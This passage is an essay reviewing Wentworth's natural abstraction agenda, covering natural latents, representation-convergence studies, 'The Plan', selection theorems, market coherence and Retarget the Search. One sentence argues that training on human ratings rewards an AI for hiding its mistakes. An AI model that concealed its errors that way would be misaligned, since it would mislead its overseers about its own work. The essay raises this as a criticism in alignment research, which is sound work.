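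The main result concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may use different latent variables, each of which satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

The "if" part follows from the basic theorem. For the "only if" part, Bob might use a complete record of the first batch as his variable. This satisfies mediation because it leaves nothing about the first batch uncertain. Alice's variable must then be a function of the first batch alone. Since Bob could have used a record of the second batch instead, her variable must also be a function of the second batch alone, which is the redundancy condition.

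If Alice is a person and Bob is an AI, the theorem guarantees that the AI's variables contain the information in the person's concept. It improves on the Telephone Theorem by covering finite systems and approximate matches. But it assumes that the two agents can agree on how to divide the world into parts, which was one of the reviewers' objections. It also shows only that a translation exists, and computing it might be impossible in practice. Wentworth and Lorell add that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. Not all systems have natural latents, so experiments are needed to determine whether human concepts are examples of them.

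### Whether trained networks converge

Most of the relevant experiments tested a similar idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as neural networks become more capable, they converge on the same internal representation of the world, even when some learn from images and others from text. Wentworth and Lorell cite this work as evidence that concepts converge.

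A network represents each input as a long list of numbers, and similar inputs usually get similar lists. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. They found each image's ten nearest neighbours according to an image model and each caption's ten nearest neighbours according to a language model, then measured how much the two sets overlapped. More capable language models overlapped more with the image models.

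*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) attributes part of the apparent convergence to the size of the networks. Some measures of similarity give wide networks high scores even when their representations are unrelated. Researchers also often report only the best match between layers, which favours deep networks because they have more layers to compare. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions to measure the scores chance would produce, then corrected for this in 204 pairs of models. After the correction, the correlation between similarity and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one common measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 for overlap between neighbours.

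They concluded that networks converge only on which items are close to each other. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that the agreement extends further. The study joined all the items in each model with the shortest possible set of links and counted the links two models shared. The overlap generally grew with capability, even after the same correction for chance. But when the lengths of the links also had to match, the agreement weakened and the trend flattened.

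A more serious challenge came from *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the original test with up to 15 million items. The overlap between an image model and a language model fell from 13.5 per cent to 0.8 per cent. In a small collection, both models may match a car with the only other car, but in a large one, the image model might pick a car in the same pose while the language model picks a caption about the same make. Pairs of image models and pairs of language models still overlapped by 35 to 62 per cent in the larger collections.

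The overlap between image and text models stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues set the neighbourhoods to one per cent of the collection, whatever its size. They therefore think these models share broad categories but organise the details differently. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words. The most recent language models no longer followed the original trend when the researchers measured capability by tests of reasoning and knowledge.

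Shi, Han and colleagues argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) that such studies can reach different conclusions because they measure different kinds of agreement. They attribute the collapse in the larger collections at least partly to the fixed number of neighbours, which covers shorter distances as a collection grows. This makes the collapse weaker evidence against convergence in general, but not against the claim that image and text models share broad structure more than fine detail.

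Even models of the same kind may share only some of their representations. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models' representations had a similarity of 0.875 in the layers before they reached a decision, but only 0.274 in the layers after it. The models seem to encode a problem in similar ways and then process it differently.

These results favour a modest version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, in which different networks learn roughly the same broad categories. This may not be enough to solve the pointers problem, where the difference between a happy person and one who only looks happy is a fine distinction within a category. The networks also learned from photographs and text that people chose to produce, so some of their agreement may reflect human interests rather than the structure of the world.

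### Concepts that depend on the mind

Some concepts may depend on how a mind works, however regular the world is. People have a concept of humour because some things make them laugh, and their concept of love comes largely from the attachments that evolution gave them. A mind without these reactions might understand gases and trees but have no use for the concepts of humour and love. Koepke and colleagues make a related point with biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that each species lives in its own perceptual world. A tick's world consists of differences in heat, and a bat's of echoes. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues against the natural abstraction hypothesis more generally.

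A defender of the hypothesis can reply that any AI that has to predict people will need a concept of love, even if it can't feel love. Two people's love for each other explains many connections between what they do on different days and in different places, as a latent variable that satisfies mediation would. Love would then be a natural abstraction for any mind that lives among humans, even if it wouldn't be one for a mind on a planet without them.

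This reply works best for situations like those the AI has already seen. An AI could learn from past examples which jokes people laugh at and still be wrong about what they would find funny in new circumstances. People can consult their own reactions in such cases, but an AI built differently might have no similar reactions to consult. An AI could misjudge human values in the same way, and a very capable AI would probably create many new circumstances.

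## Which research should come first

The theory of natural abstraction is still far from a method anyone could apply to a working AI. Wentworth put it ahead of more practical work anyway, and explained why in "The Plan", posted in December 2021. Under this plan, researchers would first sort out their confusions about agency, then build an AI that correctly learns human values and acts on them.

Wentworth uses "confusions" to mean that nobody knows which questions to ask, which approximations are safe or what they can ignore. Engineers who put satellites into orbit know these things, and can be fairly confident that their knowledge will apply to the next satellite. Researchers have no comparable knowledge of agents. For example, they can't say whether a trained network contains smaller agents or, if it does, what those agents want.

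### Theory before iteration

Engineers usually improve a product by repeatedly testing it and fixing what went wrong. Wentworth argues that this works only if they can tell when a change has brought them closer to their goal. A company that measures the wrong thing can keep testing changes to its website without becoming profitable, and nobody will reach the moon by making gliders fly further. He expects today's measures of alignment to fail in the same way.

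The 2023 version of the plan is more exact about when a measure fails. A small error everywhere does little harm. Let U be the true value of a plan and V its measured value, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. If x is the plan that measures best and y is the plan that is truly best, then

U(x) ≥ V(x) − ε ≥ V(y) − ε ≥ U(y) − 2ε

so choosing x costs at most 2ε. A measure that works in familiar cases and breaks down elsewhere is much worse, because a thorough search tends to end up where it breaks down.

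In one of Wentworth's examples, engineers want to stop a device from leaking secrets by radio, so they make sure the leaked signal has zero correlation with the secret. Suppose the secret is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the device leaks its square. The correlation is zero, yet an eavesdropper learns whether the secret is 0, which is about 0.92 bits of information. Requiring zero mutual information would have ruled out this leak and every other. Wentworth wants equally robust definitions for alignment.

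Wentworth thinks human ratings of an AI's behaviour are the bad kind of measure. Raters make systematic errors, so an AI that predicts their ratings perfectly has learned the errors too. Ratings also reward an AI for hiding its mistakes, and repeated testing doesn't help with problems nobody notices. He gave about a 10 per cent chance that natural abstractions and ordinary training on ratings would be enough to align an AI.

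Wentworth adds that developers will in any case fix whatever testing can fix, so anyone who wants to improve the odds should work on the other problems. This argument is less convincing, because a developer in a hurry may release a system with problems that more testing would have caught.

Wentworth accepts that engineering can also lead to theory. Failed attempts to build amplifiers gave physicists their first decent understanding of semiconductors. But he argues that engineers who want understanding should choose their projects differently. In 1600, people who wanted a mile-high tower as soon as possible would have done best to test materials and beams, and leave the tower until near the end. His equivalent of the beam is a "thermometer of abstraction", an instrument that would find the abstractions in any system and present them in a standard form.

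The history of the real thermometer partly counts against his view. People were measuring temperature well over a century before they had a theory of thermodynamics, so a useful instrument can sometimes come before the theory.

### Why abstraction comes first

Wentworth starts with abstraction because many other problems depend on it. Suppose someone wants a program that detects whether anything in a simulated world copies itself, as a bacterium does. A daughter cell never matches its parent atom for atom, so the program needs a definition of "copy" that ignores the right differences. Wentworth guesses that finding this definition is about 80 per cent of the problem. The pointers problem also depends on abstraction, and so does translating a network's internal concepts into human ones.

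Wentworth looks for "robust bottlenecks", which are subproblems that block many different plans. He doesn't expect any particular plan to hold up in practice, and he thinks obstacles shared by many plans probably also block the ones nobody has thought of. For example, someone trying to build a solid-state amplifier in 1940 would have needed quick prototypes and a way to see the electric fields inside them, whatever design eventually worked.

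A change of plan in Wentworth's 2022 update was a small test of this reasoning. He stopped treating human values as the only serious target. He had come to think that *corrigibility*, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, might also be a natural concept, and that researchers should find out which targets an AI's own concepts can express. His daily work didn't change, because all of these targets still required a theory of abstraction.

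That is what one would expect of a real bottleneck, but it also means that Wentworth can't discover that he has the wrong priority by changing the target. Other researchers provided better evidence. He reported that Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant, two well-known alignment theorists, had started from different places and arrived at roughly the same problem by early 2022.

### What evolution and training select for

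After abstraction, Wentworth planned to work on *selection theorems*, which would show what kinds of systems a process such as evolution or training tends to produce. He had first tried a more direct approach to agents. He took a published set of equations for how *E. coli* finds food and looked within them for a simple probabilistic model in which one unobserved cause explains several observations. The calculation was easy but extremely unstable, because the equations didn't determine a single answer. He concluded that his definition of a world model had left out constraints that people rely on without noticing.

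Selection might supply some of the missing constraints. Wentworth argues that evolution and gradient descent find *broad* optima, which take up a lot of the search space, and *robust* ones, which survive small changes in the environment.

He expects such optima to be modular, to do well in new situations, to pursue goals and to compress information. For example, an organism with separate organs for separate jobs can adapt to a new diet by changing its gut without changing its lungs. The biologist Uri Alon's textbook on biological circuits persuaded Wentworth that evolved systems have an orderly structure. Random mutations can connect almost any gene regulator to any other, but the networks that survive look nothing like random ones.

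"The Plan" says that the arguments for these properties are informal. A proof would have to state the conditions under which modularity appears, and engineers could use those conditions to tell whether a new kind of network will be modular. A curve fitted to existing networks might not hold for networks with unusual designs.

Wentworth also said this programme was a reason to expect faster progress than MIRI had made. He thought MIRI had mostly asked how to design an AI with provable guarantees, whereas researchers working on a general theory of agents can use data from bacteria, markets and trained networks. By 2023 he had come to think that singular learning theory had the right picture for selection theorems, and he was content to leave much of that work to the people already doing it.

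### Markets and utility functions

The talk's section on coherence gives an example of how Wentworth thinks the existing theory needs to be fixed. He had said on the AXRP podcast that a market can resist exploitation without having a utility function, and even a market with only two traders illustrates why.

Ann always spends two thirds of her wealth on Apple shares and the rest on Google. Ben spends one third on Apple and the rest on Google. Together they own 150 shares of each company. If Ann has three quarters of the wealth, the share of all wealth that goes to Apple is

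3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 1/3 = 7/12

and the other 5/12 goes to Google. There are equally many shares of each, so one Apple share trades for 7/5, or 1.4, Google shares. If Ben has three quarters of the wealth, the fractions swap and an Apple share trades for only about 0.71 Google shares.

An outsider who offers one Google share for one Apple share will therefore be refused in the first market but find a seller in the second, although both markets own the same things. Neither market can be exploited, because Ann and Ben each accept only trades that leave them at least as well off, and they have already made every trade with each other that would benefit both.

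In the talk, Wentworth treated such a system as a group of subagents. In 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley went further and argued that the coherence theorems people in AI safety often cite do not exist. The famous theorems prove that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if it maximised expected utility. He argued that none of them proves that an agent that breaks the axioms must accept a sure loss.

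His main example was the axiom that an agent can rank any two options. Suppose a traveller prefers a beach holiday with breakfast to the same holiday without it, but can't rank a mountain holiday against either. The traveller might swap the beach with breakfast for the mountains, then swap the mountains for the beach without breakfast, and end up worse off. The traveller can prevent this by never choosing an option that is worse than one already turned down. A traveller who follows this rule suffers no sure loss but still has no utility function.

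Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell answered a related question later that year in "Why Not Subagents?", which revised Wentworth's earlier view. They argued that subagents with gaps in their joint preferences often have a reason to close them. Suppose Ann and Ben must both approve any change. On half the days, a proposed change would give Ann 3 units of benefit and leave Ben 1 unit worse off. On the other days, the roles are reversed. If each vetoes the changes that hurt them, no change goes through. If they agree in advance to accept all these changes, each gains an average of 1 unit a day.

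The same reasoning applies to the market. If Ann and Ben both dislike risk and agree on the odds, they will want to insure each other against changes in their shares of the wealth. Suppose the insurance keeps Ann's share at three quarters. The market then behaves exactly like one agent that maximises

7/12 × log(Apple shares) + 5/12 × log(Google shares)

and its history no longer matters.

This restores the utility function, but only for subagents that can foresee the offers and keep their agreements. The parts of a bacterium can't make agreements, so somebody would have to show that selection produces the same result for them. The answer also matters for safety, because Thornley has proposed building AI systems that have no preference about when people shut them down, which would work only if that gap in their preferences lasts.

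A commenter on the second video argued that evolution favours something like *functional decision theory*, which tells an agent to choose as though it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. The commenter's example was revenge. Taking revenge after being harmed only leaves the avenger worse off, but people are less likely to harm a creature if they can predict that it will retaliate, so evolution may favour a disposition to take revenge.

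Wentworth thought this sounded roughly right but doubted that functional decision theory was exactly what evolution selects for. If two organisms behaved identically but had completely different genomes, their decisions would count as one under the theory. Evolution would presumably favor treating them that way only if the organisms shared genes. The commenter agreed and wondered whether relatives cooperate because of their decision theory at all, or just because they both benefit from spreading the same genes.

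### Retargeting the search

By 2023, the second step of the plan had changed. Wentworth now hoped to understand abstraction well enough for *interpretability*, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, and then to use "Retarget the Search", an idea he had proposed in 2022. The idea assumes that a capable AI will contain a general-purpose search process, which takes a goal and finds a way to achieve it. Researchers would look through the AI's concepts for a good goal, such as human values, and write that concept into the place where the search process reads its goal, so they wouldn't have to rely on ratings to teach the AI what to want.

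Existing tools can't do this reliably. As a baseline, Wentworth considered ROME, a technique that edits facts in a language model by slightly adjusting its weights. He expects it to fail because the parts it edits usually represent several unrelated things at once. He blames this on researchers choosing units of representation, such as single neurons, because they are easy to measure. With a theory of abstraction, researchers should be able to identify the units the network really uses.

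Some critics doubt that there will be a search process to retarget. Search is slower than rules of thumb, and developers select strongly for efficiency. Humans, the only general intelligences these critics know of, seem to act largely on impulse and habit.

Commenters on the 2025 update raised a related objection. One argued that a mind's values are spread throughout it, in habits, principles, drives and its understanding of what things are for, so changing them to something precise would be about as hard as writing a new mind. The commenter asked readers to imagine editing a person to spend their life proving a particular theorem, print the proof on every planet in the galaxy and then destroy all intelligent life, including themselves. This goal is much simpler than human values, but no small edit to a brain seems likely to produce it.

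Another commenter replied that people can easily plan as if they had quite different goals, and that these plans aren't much worse than their ordinary ones. The ability to plan therefore seems largely separate from the goals, at least for short periods. People also solve problems by breaking them into smaller ones, and whatever does the solving must accept a new target each time. An edit might be able to take over that mechanism.

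The critic accepted this for a ten-minute task but not for a lifetime. Suppose a clever person has 50 years alone on a comfortable island, and someone edits their brain at the start so that they will work on one hard mathematical problem. Sooner or later they will ask why they are doing it. Solving the problem requires the ability to ask open-ended questions, and it is hard to see how an edit could remove only that one. After several hours' thought, the critic became somewhat more optimistic about well-defined research problems, provided that losing most of the person's effort was acceptable.

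The reply shows that a planner can take on a new goal temporarily. Wentworth's plan needs the new goal to last while the AI learns, reflects and perhaps changes itself, and nobody in the exchange offered a mechanism for that. If concepts depend on a mind's architecture, as the objection holds, the target is also harder to find. But another commenter noted that even an AI that shared every human concept would need someone to point it at the right one.

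### The forecasts and the record

"The Plan" made unusually specific forecasts. Wentworth gave his plan a better than even chance of working before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks, killed everyone. His median estimate was that AGI would arrive in 10 to 15 years. He hoped to have efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022, and expected alignment research to have a shared set of questions and tools in about five years.

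Wentworth wrote in December 2022 that the algorithms "basically didn't happen". He and a colleague had tried to compute natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid, with almost no success. A narrower test on a small image-generating network went better. He had also spent much of the year at conferences and training other researchers. He still thought he was on course, because he had privately estimated that the whole plan would take eight years, three for the core theory and five to put it into practice. But he noted that when theory runs ahead of practice, it can be a sign that the theory is losing touch with reality.

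He and Lorell tried to close the gap by building a product. In late 2023 and early 2024, they spent three or four months on an image editor that would let people change natural latents inside an image generator, such as by moving one person's head. They took the quickest route at every step, and the editor didn't work very well. They learned little from the failure, and Wentworth later called the project a major mistake. They also spent several weeks applying the theory to fluid simulation, which produced nothing notable.

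A failed shortcut is weak evidence against the theory, but Wentworth's reply to the engineers relies on the practical feedback these projects were meant to provide. *Natural Abstractions*, the 2023 review that had already complained of missing experiments, also criticised his research methods. Other readers asked why he didn't test his ideas on language models. He answered that results from today's networks may not carry over to future ones, and that images have a simpler relationship to the physical world than text does.

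The deadline for the forecast of a shared paradigm is the end of 2026. In 2022 Wentworth thought he could see the paradigm's general shape, and he gave a 40 per cent chance that the field would converge within a year or two on decoding the internal language of networks. By the end of 2024 he had largely given up hope of a shared paradigm, and he put the chance of a good outcome below 50 per cent. He and Lorell estimated that they would have to become three or four times as productive to be on track. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, part of a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the subject has the equivalent of one to ten people working on it full time.

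"The Plan" had allowed for a weaker success, in which Wentworth would have a workable paradigm that nobody else adopted. At the end of 2025 he didn't seem to have such a paradigm yet. The 2025 update describes natural latents as a foothold and says the search for the next foothold is "wide open".

He had also said in 2021 that he would change strategy only when AGI was 18 to 24 months away, and would then put something together from whatever people understood. At the end of 2024 he thought that AI able to improve itself might be two or three years off, but considered about ten years more likely, with a slump in AI along the way. The slump hasn't come. The 2025 update sets no date, and the plan is now to stay with the foundations until "very late in the game". Wentworth argues that people who don't understand alignment can't tell whether an AI's research on it is any good. That is a fair reason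 to keep learning, but the strategy now depends on noticing in time that AGI is close.

There are two ways to look for the next result to build on. One is to start from the physical world and study what makes an abstraction suit a particular system. Natural latents can pick out the energy, volume and number of particles of a gas, but they don't yield the law that connects these quantities to its pressure, or show how a mind should represent such quantities. Wentworth wonders whether the answer involves diagrams of boxes and connecting lines, since engineers and scientists draw them for almost everything.

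A commenter suggested that people draw such diagrams simply because they can't keep track of many interacting causes at once. No textbook has a diagram to explain why methanol freezes at −98°C and not −96°C, because it would need so many arrows that nobody could follow it. If that is right, the diagrams look the way they do more because of the limits of human memory than because of the structure of the world.

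The other branch starts from minds. Researchers would train several kinds of network on images or video of the physical world and look for general rules about how patterns in the data end up inside a network. Such rules would let them read natural abstractions out of a trained network before they have a full theory of what abstractions are. Wentworth says this branch is much less developed.

Several commenters thought he was still trying to generalise too early. One compared him to the philosophers whom Francis Bacon criticised for leaping from a few examples to the most general principles. This commenter had found that natural latents group together things linguists distinguish, such as a particular tree and the category of trees, and recommended studying individual words in detail before theorising. Another said asking for the formula for good concepts is like asking for the formula for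 a strong economy, and guessed that 10,000 people in history had contributed as much to understanding concepts as Wentworth and Lorell.

The first commenter rejected that number and ranked Wentworth third among thinkers on the philosophy of alignment, but still doubted that the mathematics was useful. The second then conceded that the number might be nearer 1,000. Wentworth answers the charge of too few cases in the 2023 version, where he describes how he and Lorell work from day to day. They talk through how the mathematics would apply to awkward examples, such as a rigid object simulated first as connected particles and then as a grid of cells that light up wherever the object is. Under a good definition, both simulations should contain the same object.
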